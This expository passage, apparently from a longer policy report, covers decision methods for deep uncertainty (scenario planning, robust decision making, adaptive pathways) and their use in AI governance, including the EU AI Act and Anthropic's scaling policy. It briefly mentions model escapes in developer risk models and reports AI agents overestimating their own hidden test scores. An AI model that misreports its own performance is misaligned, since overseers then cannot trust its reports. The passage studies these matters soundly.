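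A second argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the one-in-a-million risk in the first example rises only to about two in a million. Two reports that use the same data and assumptions aren't independent. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking an argument's predictions against smaller accidents, which happen often enough to compare. If a developer's risk model predicts one minor escape in 1,000 tests and there have been six in the last hundred, its prediction about a major escape isn't trustworthy either.

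### AI forecasters and their blind spots

Governments may come to rely on AI forecasts, so it matters whether AI systems allow for what they may have missed. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, has measured how often such agents discuss this possibility. *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four agents that answered 1,367 questions and explained their forecasts. Another AI agent read each explanation and ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in it.

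Three of the habits concern blind spots. In a pre-mortem, a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. Considering other perspectives means asking how someone with different assumptions would read the same evidence. Considering wildcards means thinking about events outside any trend. The table gives the share of explanations in which each habit ranked among the top three.

| Agent | Pre-mortem | Other perspectives | Wildcards | Sum |
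|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's agent | 37.8% | 20.3% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 7% |

Schwarz adds the three figures and says the best agent's explanations focus on these habits 61% of the time. The sum may count some explanations twice, since two of the habits can rank in the top three. The true share is between 38% and 61% for FutureSearch's agent and between 9.5% and 15% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap is large either way.

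The gap is less informative than it looks. FutureSearch's agent is the company's own product, and its explanations have set sections for the strongest arguments on each side. An agent that always fills in those sections will score well even if doing so doesn't change its forecast. A version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models under test, did the ranking. FutureSearch's agent did make better forecasts than the others, but Schwarz says the study can't show whether these habits were the reason.

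Wildcards are the closest of the three to unknown unknowns, and even the best agent seldom wrote much about them. Most of its score came from pre-mortems, which produce more named possibilities. On a question about whether Congress would pass a temporary funding law, for example, it listed three ways its forecast could fail, beginning with a shutdown of several months. Pre-mortems like this make the list longer but don't give a probability for what is still missing.

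*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) classifies the question set BTF-2 as a backtest, which means that agents forecast events whose outcomes are already available for scoring. The questions were chosen without looking at the outcomes, which is an advantage over sets built from news articles that report what happened. But like the 2022 tournament, BTF-2 can only test forecasts of events that someone thought to ask about.

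*OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer test, measured whether AI agents allow enough for what they can't see, instead of how often they mention it. It gives agents long engineering tasks with some test cases to practise on, then scores the work on hidden ones. Each model read the log of its own attempt and predicted its hidden score. The instructions pointed out the difference between the practice and hidden cases and asked the model to name the main risk. Every model still predicted too high a score on average, with errors ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon.

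When the hidden cases differed from the practice ones by design, the agents expected only 27% of the drop in their scores. They expected 55% of it when the practice cases came with answers. Like the agents, the students with the shortened fault trees had a warning that something was missing and adjusted too little. An official who asks an AI agent what it might have overlooked may therefore get a sensible list of risks and a forecast that is still overconfident. She would do better to record how far the agent's past forecasts missed and widen the next one by that much.

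## Choosing a policy without a complete list of futures

An official may have a good estimate of the chance of an event she hasn't listed and still not know which policy to choose. Planners in oil companies, armies and water authorities have faced the same problem, and the table sets out four methods they have developed.

| Method | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning | The forces that could shape the future | A few contrasting stories to test plans against |
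| Assumption-based planning | A plan that already exists | The assumptions that could ruin it, with warning signs and precautions |
| Robust decision making | Several policies and a computer model | The conditions in which each policy fails |
| Adaptive pathways | A goal and the measures that could reach it | A first step and the later steps it leaves open |

### Scenario planning at Shell

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND research institute, wrote imagined futures for military planners in the 1950s. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell developed the best-known business version in the early 1970s. A typical exercise now has five steps:

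1. Planners name the decision and interview the people who will make it.
2. They list the forces that could affect it and separate the settled ones, such as how many people will reach working age in ten years, from the uncertain ones.
3. They choose the two uncertain forces that matter most and combine two values of each into four futures.
4. They write a story of how each future comes about.
5. Managers test their plans against every story and note the early signs of each.

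An official working on AI might build scenarios around how fast AI progresses and whether China and the United States cooperate. She would normally not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so that her colleagues don't ignore the less likely ones.

Wack described Shell's experience in two articles in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. His first scenarios failed because they only set out uncertainties that managers already knew about. In 1972 his team looked at what the oil-exporting countries wanted. Some would soon earn more than they could spend, so they had a reason to leave oil in the ground. The team also showed managers that the future they expected would need "three miracles" at once. In October 1973 Arab exporters cut production, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. By Wack's account, Shell adapted faster than its competitors.

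This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because Wack was describing his own work and there is no way to know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. An embargo was also a known possibility, since Arab states had tried one in 1967. The scenarios seem to have made managers take an underweighted possibility seriously, which is useful but different from finding one that nobody had listed.

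### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed its method for the US Army around 1990. The Army had been planning for the most likely future, based on current trends, and then the Soviet bloc collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, begin with the plan instead of the future. An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan relies on, and it is important if its failure would force large changes to the plan. The method has five steps:

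1. Planners list the important assumptions, including those nobody has written down.
2. They pick out the vulnerable ones, which a plausible event could break during the planning period.
3. They choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing.
4. They take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. They take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

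Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner on a restaurant's patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, and reserving the table is a shaping action. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action. The host may also have made assumptions without noticing them, such as that the guest eats seafood.

The Army's draft doctrine rested on 23 assumptions, 15 stated and 8 unstated. Some of the stated ones mattered little. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other countries' forces but could operate in much the same way without them. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine had no plan in case they weren't.

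This method is better suited to unlisted developments than scenario planning. A plan has a limited number of parts, and many different events can break the same assumption, so planners can guard against its failure without naming every event. For instance, the American order of June 2026 lets agencies test AI models shortly before release, which works as a safeguard only if a model does no serious harm before then. Anyone who asked what would happen if a model did cause harm earlier would have had a reason to check how securely developers ran their own tests, without having to imagine hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, since the order relied on many other assumptions too.

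Planners still need some imagination to find the vulnerable assumptions in step 2, because they have to think of plausible events that could break them. They can also see a change and decide that it doesn't concern them. Dewar and colleagues cite the Swiss watchmakers who produced the first digital watch and dismissed it as a curiosity. The method also needs an existing plan to examine, and *Assumption-Based Planning* warns that it "is not useful for planning from scratch".

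There is little proof that the method works. In late 2000, reviewers noticed that a manufacturer's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had done so. Dewar concedes that nobody can easily count the surprises a method has prevented. The 1993 report proposed judging the method by whether planners find it useful. That is a low standard, because people can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

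### Robust decision making

When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet took weeks to get there. At RAND, people who distrusted computer simulations of combat challenged the modellers to use that time to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

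Steve Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, later worked on how an imperfect model could still help someone decide. Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s they were separately studying climate change and the move of eastern European countries to market economies, two problems that also resisted forecasting. In the method that the three developed, as Lempert and colleagues explain, planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. The work goes in a loop:

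1. The people involved agree on the goals, the possible policies and the main uncertainties. They don't have to agree on the odds.
2. A computer model estimates how each policy would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain values.
3. Software searches the results for the conditions that best separate a policy's failures from its successes.
4. Analysts show what each policy gains and gives up.
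5. Everyone revises the policies, often by adding steps to take if conditions worsen, and runs the model again.

A policy is robust if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In a 2012 study, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested how the river was managed against 23,508 futures. They found that the states on the lower river could run short if the average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The states could watch for these conditions without agreeing on a climate forecast. They also went ahead with some measures that looked worthwhile in most futures. But in some of the driest futures, none of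 the packages of measures they considered was enough.

Even a list of 23,508 futures can be incomplete. The analysts produced it by combining 1,959 versions of the river's flow with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules, so every future was a mixture of the same three uncertainties. Similarly, a ministry could test an AI policy against a million speeds of technical progress and still not consider an espionage scandal at a chip company.

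### A regret table and the future it left out

Analysts often compare policies by regret, which is how much more the chosen policy costs than the policy that would have been best in the future that occurred. In this invented example, a government can license AI developers now, make no rule, or build capacity by training inspectors and collecting information. The table gives the cost of each policy, with its regret in brackets.

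| Policy | Slow progress | Fast and safe progress | Severe incident | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 5 (5) | 8 (8) | 3 (0) | 8 |
| No rule | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 20 (17) | 17 |
| Building capacity | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 8 (5) | 5 |

In a severe incident, licensing has the lowest loss, 3. Having no rule has a loss of 20, so its regret is 20 − 3 = 17. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Here that policy is building capacity.

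The table can also show how closely officials need to agree about the odds. If slow progress and fast, safe progress are equally likely, going without a rule has the lowest expected cost when the chance of a severe incident is below 14%. Building capacity has the lowest from 14% to 47%, and licensing does above 47%. Two officials who put the chance at 20% and 40% can therefore both choose to build capacity, even though they disagree about the odds.

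Now suppose that the new agency fails to protect the confidential files it has collected from developers. Hackers steal them, and the government has to deal with the damage. Building capacity leads to a loss of 12 in this future, because the agency holds the most files and the government depends on it for everything. Licensing leads to a loss of 6, since the licence conditions still bind the companies. Having no rule leads to a loss of only 1, because an existing department held just a few files.

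| Policy | Cost if the agency fails | Regret in that future | Largest regret over all four futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing now | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| No rule | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Building capacity | 12 | 11 | 11 |

Licensing now wins. None of the original costs have changed, and nobody has estimated how likely the agency is to fail.

Adding the missing future also changes the results of other decision rules, though not all in the same way. If every future counts equally, building capacity has the lowest average cost over the first three futures, at 4, but having no rule has the lowest over all four, at 5.25. Robust decision making often counts the futures in which a policy's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 5, building capacity passes in all of the first three futures, more than either of the other two policies. When the fourth is included, every policy passes in three of the four.

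The choice can also depend on which policies are listed. If the first table included a complete ban on AI development, with costs of 15, 15 and 0, the ban's largest regret would be 15, so nobody following Savage's rule would choose it. But because the ban would cost nothing in a severe incident, adding it would raise the largest regret of building capacity from 5 to 8, the same as licensing's.

A claim that a policy is robust covers only the futures and alternative policies that someone has considered. A consultant who tells a minister that a policy is robust should list them, and the minister should ask what would happen if the institutions meant to carry out the policy failed. Planners can easily leave out this possibility because they design an agency on the assumption that it will work.

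### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

When no policy does well in every future, a government can choose a first step and prepare to change course. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for this, developed from work on water management in the Netherlands. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) defines a measure's adaptation tipping point as the point at which changing conditions mean it no longer meets its goal. Planners work out each measure's tipping point and which other measures could replace it. They then draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with measures as lines and tipping points as transfer stations. The finished plan names the first actions, the long-term options and the signals for switching.

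Planners can define a tipping point without knowing when they will reach it. Suppose a flood wall works until the sea has risen by 1,000 millimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by 10 millimetres a year, it will rise 200 millimetres during the work, so the government must start when the rise reaches 800 millimetres, whether that happens in 2060 or 2090. But if the rise speeds up during the work, the new wall won't be ready in time.

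The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London and the surrounding area from tidal floods, is a well-known example of this approach. It dates from 2012, before the 2013 paper, so it does not apply the finished method. The Environment Agency monitors factors such as sea level, the number of homes and the condition of flood defences every five years, and updates the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*.

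The first ten-year review found that sea level in the estuary rose by an average of 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 over the longer period from 1911, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). It also found that climate change was making flood defences deteriorate faster, although most were still in good condition (*Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*). The 2023 update moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The update also corrected an error in the plan, which lowered the projected loss of tidal habitat by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598, according to *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

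The reviews have continued, and in August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year review to its web page *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). This is good evidence that a government can keep monitoring for a long time and act on what it finds. But the plan's largest choice, how to replace or improve the Thames Barrier, is still to come. Finding out that a wall must be higher also does little good without the money to build it. In UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group letter to the Secretary of State*, the plan's own advisers ask ministers for long-term funding and for legal status in the planning system.

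Planners can combine dynamic adaptive policy pathways with robust decision making. In *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) found that robust decision making is better at showing where a plan fails, while the pathways method is better at showing what to do next.

Adaptive pathways are harder to use for AI than for sea-level rise. Tide gauges give one number that changes slowly and that everyone accepts. If an AI ability doubles every six months and a law takes two years to pass, the ability will have grown sixteenfold by the time the law passes. Deciding on the response in advance shortens the delay, but only for changes that someone has chosen to measure.

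### Evidence on whether the exercises work

Consultants have sold these exercises more often than researchers have tested them, and most of the tests measure what participants think afterwards rather than how well their decisions turn out. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Phadnis and colleagues asked experts to judge transport investments before and after working through scenarios. The scenarios did not consistently make the experts more or less confident. Experts rated an investment higher if it had been useful in a scenario and lower if it hadn't, and more of them preferred flexible investments afterwards. It was impossible to tell whether these were better choices, because the results were decades away.

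Scenarios can also distort judgment. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes an exercise in which forecasters imagined several possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession. Imagining each future in detail made it seem more likely, and the forecasters' probabilities added up to more than 100%. The most open-minded forecasters were the most affected. People in the fault-tree experiment made the opposite error, giving too little weight to causes missing from the diagram. Scenarios are therefore a poor source of probabilities, although they may still reveal an option or a danger that planners had missed.

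The psychologist Gary Klein popularised premortems as a way for teams to explain a plan's failure before it happens. He has written that this kind of thinking makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The claim goes back to *Back to the Future* (1989), in which Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons when the event was certain. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct.

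Veinott, Klein and Wiggins later tested the premortem more directly in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 people in five groups a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem, three criticised the plan in other ways, such as listing its disadvantages, and one used no particular technique. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most. That is helpful if the people were overconfident, as people often are, but the plan was never used in a real epidemic, so the study couldn't show whether they were. Since a premortem takes only about an hour, modest evidence may be enough to justify one.

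Role-playing has the best evidence, at least for predicting what people will do. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials, companies or enemies responding to a developing crisis. Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) used six real conflicts whose outcomes the participants didn't know. People who only read the descriptions predicted 28% of the decisions correctly, and experts in game theory predicted 37%. When groups acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. This matters for AI policy, where surprises often come from how governments and companies react. But the study covered only six conflicts, and participants chose from lists of possible decisions, so it doesn't show that role-playing reveals outcomes nobody has listed.

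Even an exercise that identifies the right problem may change nothing. In February 2016, English health officials held a tabletop exercise about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and discussed contact tracing and quarantine. The scenario was close enough to COVID-19 to be useful, but the government's main pandemic plan remained one for influenza. In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had often failed to act on the lessons of its exercises.

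### Uses in AI policy

Recommendations to apply these methods to AI are more common than full applications. Bun recommended robust decision making to New Zealand in 2023. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) recommended that organisations using language models for planning borrow from methods for deep uncertainty, because nobody yet knew how well the models handled it.

By 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had published scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gave them no probabilities and said the evidence could not rule any of them out. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) uses these scenarios to design a framework for ministries, courts and regulators that should remain usable whether progress slows, continues or speeds up. Each institution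 would monitor what AI can do and sort its own uses of AI by risk. It would also decide some responses in advance, such as suspending a system after a certain pattern of incidents.

Xavier acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework. The framework also has the same weakness as the regret table, because its main futures differ only in the speed of progress. It can work at every speed and still have no provision for a developer's collapse or a court ruling that voids its rules. The fixed reviews partly remedy this, since they cover incidents, near misses and dependence on suppliers at any speed of progress.

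The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), which drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, tells a single detailed story of very fast progress with two possible endings. This makes it closer to an illustrated forecast than to scenario planning, which would give readers several different worlds to plan for. A single vivid story can also make its events seem more likely than they are, as Tetlock found.

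*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues found that races between players were often destabilising and that players usually had to cooperate to avoid disaster. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games, and the game's rules may have encouraged these patterns. Nobody compared players with similar officials who hadn't played.

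In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. It used them to write a guide to sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. The guide shows that an exercise can lead to a usable procedure, but not that the procedure worked better than one written without the exercise.

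### The case for expected value

A decision theorist may object that these methods are unnecessary because planners could give every future a probability, including a catch-all for anything unlisted, multiply each probability by the loss in that future, and choose the policy with the lowest total. Even a choice made without stated probabilities makes sense only for some range of odds. In the four-future example, licensing was the minimax-regret choice, but it has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of a severe incident is above about 23%, whatever the odds of the other futures. An official who thinks the chance is 10% would be acting against her own judgment if she followed the minimax-regret rule.

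This is a good objection to relying on minimax regret alone, but a catch-all has a probability and no costs attached. Suppose the official returns to the first three futures and gives slow progress 30%, fast and safe progress 30%, a severe incident 15% and "something else" 25%. The named futures contribute an expected cost of 4.35 for licensing, 3 for no rule and 2.4 for building capacity. Building capacity is ahead, but having no rule becomes the better choice if building capacity costs over 2.4 more than having no rule when "something else" happens.

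In the future where the agency fails, building capacity costs 11 more than having no rule. In another unlisted future, trained inspectors might be the only people who can stop an attack, and building capacity could cost 11 less. The official can't average over cases she hasn't thought of, and replacing the 25% with a more accurate figure wouldn't help her much.

She could assume that the differences cancel out, which would leave building capacity as the best choice. That is reasonable if she knows nothing about how the policies respond to surprises, but she usually knows something. A ministry with a record of past surprises could compare how much harm they did under flexible and inflexible policies, and use the average difference for the catch-all. Without such a record, she can still use the 2.4 as a test. Building capacity is unlikely to do that much worse than having no rule if the government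 can close the new agency within a month and never lets it hold developers' most sensitive files, but it easily could if the agency would have a ten-year budget and the only copy of every test result.

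## Rules that are written to be changed

A government that can close a badly chosen agency within a month limits the damage when something unexpected happens. Lawmakers can make rules similarly easy to change. They can't predict every development that will affect a rule, but they can decide in advance who may change it, how quickly and on what evidence. The European Union's AI Act shows why they might want this flexibility, because its first draft had no category that properly fit ChatGPT.

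### The AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the supplier had in mind. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as ranking job applicants. The supplier of an ordinary chatbot only had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

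This suits a program sold for ranking job applicants. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had no single purpose. It could write a poem, correct computer code or rank job applicants, depending on what the user typed. An employer who used it for ranking could have taken on duties that only OpenAI had the information to meet, such as describing the model's training data.

Some governments had noticed the gap earlier. OpenAI had launched GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in 2020. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations between national governments, proposed an article on general-purpose systems. The governments' joint position of 6 December 2022 covered such systems but left the Commission to work out the details later. ChatGPT had been released only six days before, so it can't have been the reason they were included. The drafters of 2021 hadn't listed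 general-purpose AI, and ChatGPT made it urgent to address.

In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of such models to its version of the law. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted, wanting the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models themselves to codes of conduct. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young companies building their own models, had lobbied against binding rules. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks.

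The deal added a chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must provide documentation and a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that fixed risk categories fail because people repurpose and recombine AI systems, and because companies redesign or relabel products to stay out of the strict categories. The paper contains no data, so it can't show how often companies do this. ChatGPT is good evidence for the point about repurposing, since the same model can be harmless in one use and high-risk in another.

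The chapter on general-purpose models, which was added to the law in a hurry, began to apply in August 2025 as planned. The older part of the law has had more trouble. Most of its high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to meet them were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. They moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

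The European institutions amended the Act in about eight months once a deadline was close and most of them wanted the same thing. This weakens the view, held by Kolt and colleagues in 2025, that the Act is hard to amend. However, one postponement is not a policy reversal, and the new bans tightened the law.

### Delegated powers

A delegated power lets officials change a specified part of a law without new legislation. The Commission has this power over the 10²⁵ threshold. A change it drafts takes effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. Either can also revoke the power.

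The number needs this treatment because it can become too low or too high. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. At fourfold growth, the largest model would use 64 times as much after three years. A threshold that once covered only the largest models would then cover many far behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it.

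Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable values a model uses at each step) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 has about 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. R1 needed comparatively little training beyond V3's, so it was probably below the threshold too. The Commission can still put a model below the threshold in the strict group for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users.

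Delegated powers work less well when a surprise falls outside the part of the law that officials may change. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, but only within eight areas the law already names, such as employment, education and migration. Adding a ninth would take new legislation. A similar power in the 2021 draft would not have solved the problem of ChatGPT, because it only let the Commission add uses, and ChatGPT had no particular use. Delegated powers are therefore better suited to underweighted developments, where the category is right but the number is wrong, than to unlisted ones.

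Officials may also leave the power unused. Kolt and colleagues point out that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to the high-risk list or remove one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since nobody can write a rule for every contingency. But officials with discretion and no deadline can keep putting the decision off for more urgent work.

Courts are another obstacle in the United States. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A vague power that Congress wrote for unforeseen events might fail that test in the most important cases.

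### The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, has the most successful procedure of this kind. Expert panels assess the science, the substitutes and the costs at least every four years. Any country can then propose an "adjustment" to the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, as long as it does so at least six months before a meeting. The countries try to agree unanimously. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote.

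An adjustment needs no ratification and binds every member six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years.

The procedure tightened the limits on the main CFCs twice in five years.

| Year of agreement | Limit for developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve use by 1998 |
| 1990 | End use by 2000, with a few exceptions |
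| 1992 | End use by 1996, with a few exceptions |

Developing countries had about ten more years. The members have also used adjustments to phase out other chemicals sooner, including a group of CFC substitutes in 2007.

As with the AI Act, adding a category is much harder than changing a number. A new chemical needs an amendment, which takes longer. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments didn't agree to an amendment limiting them until 2016, and it took effect in 2019 for the countries that had ratified it.

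The procedure also worked under favourable conditions. A small number of companies made CFCs, governments could count the tonnes, and substitutes arrived sooner than most people expected. When members met in 1992, they were mostly deciding how fast to carry out a phase-out they already knew was possible. The operations in a training run can also be counted, but they predict the harm a model might do much less reliably than tonnes of a known chemical predict ozone loss.

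### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Because people who want to keep the rule have to get it renewed, sunset clauses suit measures a government adopts in a hurry after a surprise.

Lawmakers may renew expiring rules with little change. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent. The expiry date removed very little, but that doesn't prove it failed, since the provisions may have been worth keeping.

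A useful rule can also lapse by accident. The 2015 US law on sharing information about cyber threats had support from both parties, but it expired at the end of September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress revived it in November, in the bill that reopened the government. For the six weeks in between, companies had less legal protection when they warned each other about attacks.

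Institutional friction explains both results. Where passing anything is difficult, the main effect of an expiry date is that the rule lapses if lawmakers do nothing, whereas an ordinary law would stay in force. A government that thinks a missing rule would be more dangerous than an outdated one should therefore prefer a scheduled review, which leaves the rule in force while somebody examines it.

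### Scheduled reviews and planned adaptation

The AI Act requires the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. American experience suggests that many promised reviews never take place.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that had made reviews work. They counted a programme only if the government had committed in advance to reconsider a policy from scratch and had arranged to gather new evidence for that purpose, a combination they call planned adaptation.

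Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered reviews of old rules. Only Bush's 1992 order, which gave agencies 90 days to examine all their rules, left a public record of results. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on the administration's regulatory reforms, later wrote that it was difficult to pinpoint specific changes that came from the order.

The team started with a 1996 report on that exercise. It covered nearly 40 agencies but gave the team only 11 candidates. Administrative lawyers, officials and others suggested 12 more, and 9 government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32. The team then tried to confirm that each initiative had happened and had changed the substance of rules rather than the paperwork. More than half failed. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the team couldn't confirm that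 any agency had kept them.

They dropped a few other programmes because officials had changed rules without collecting evidence, and several because officials had collected evidence without changing rules. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff didn't know of any rule it had adjusted as a result. Five programmes remained:

- The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews its limits on six common air pollutants.
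- Independent investigators examine civil air accidents and recommend changes to the aviation regulator.
- The FDA watches for side effects after it approves a drug.
- Scientific panels update the recommended daily amounts of nutrients for people.
- Similar panels do the same for farm animals, pets and laboratory animals.

Even this short list includes some weak examples. McCray and colleagues call the FDA's programme a weak form of planned adaptation because busy doctors had little reason to report side effects. Both nutrition programmes had lost regular funding and carried out a review only when someone found sponsors for it.

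The search was informal and could have missed quiet successes, so five in 32 is not a reliable success rate. The search gives better evidence about the promised review cycles, because an agency that had completed its reviews would have had good reason to mention them when the researchers asked.

The air pollution programme is the best example. In 1977 Congress added a last-minute requirement to review the limits every five years. The EPA repeatedly missed the schedule, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It still completed reviews for the six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. The first rule on particles covered all the dust and soot in the air. Studies then linked the smaller particles most strongly to illness, so the EPA switched to particles below 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those below 2.5.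 The reviews let the EPA change what the rule measured, which it could not have done with only a power to adjust the numerical limit.

Three features of the programme probably helped. Outsiders could enforce the deadline in court. A separate committee of scientists judged the evidence before EPA officials considered the rule. Congress paid for research on particles, timed for the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question that a government treats as closed, so setting a review date can prompt some of the research that the review needs.

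The regulator itself did not ask for planned adaptation in any of the main cases. Officials told the researchers that they couldn't afford to re-examine old rules. They may also fear looking indecisive, and it is harder to make companies comply with a rule they expect to be relaxed. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing and disrupts their plans.

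An interval that suits air pollution may be too long for AI, but a very short one also causes problems. Anthropic at first promised a full assessment of its models at least every three months. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had made its teams put frequent testing ahead of other work.

### Triggers and Anthropic's policy

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that leads to a specified action when it is met. In an adaptive pathway, for example, the trigger can be a certain rise in sea level. An if-then commitment is a promise by a company or government to act on a trigger, and it can work faster than a review.

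Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known use of triggers in AI. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would apply stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause training or hold back the model. Anthropic described the nearest levels in detail and left the later ones mostly blank, because it didn't yet know what they would require.

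One of the triggers worked in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company could no longer show that the risk from its new model was low, so it acted without waiting for proof that the risk was high. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic would not have made its filters so hard to get around without something like this policy. He helped develop the idea of such policies and works at Anthropic, so he is not neutral, but his account is more believable because he admits he isn't sure the filters were worth the effort.

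Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

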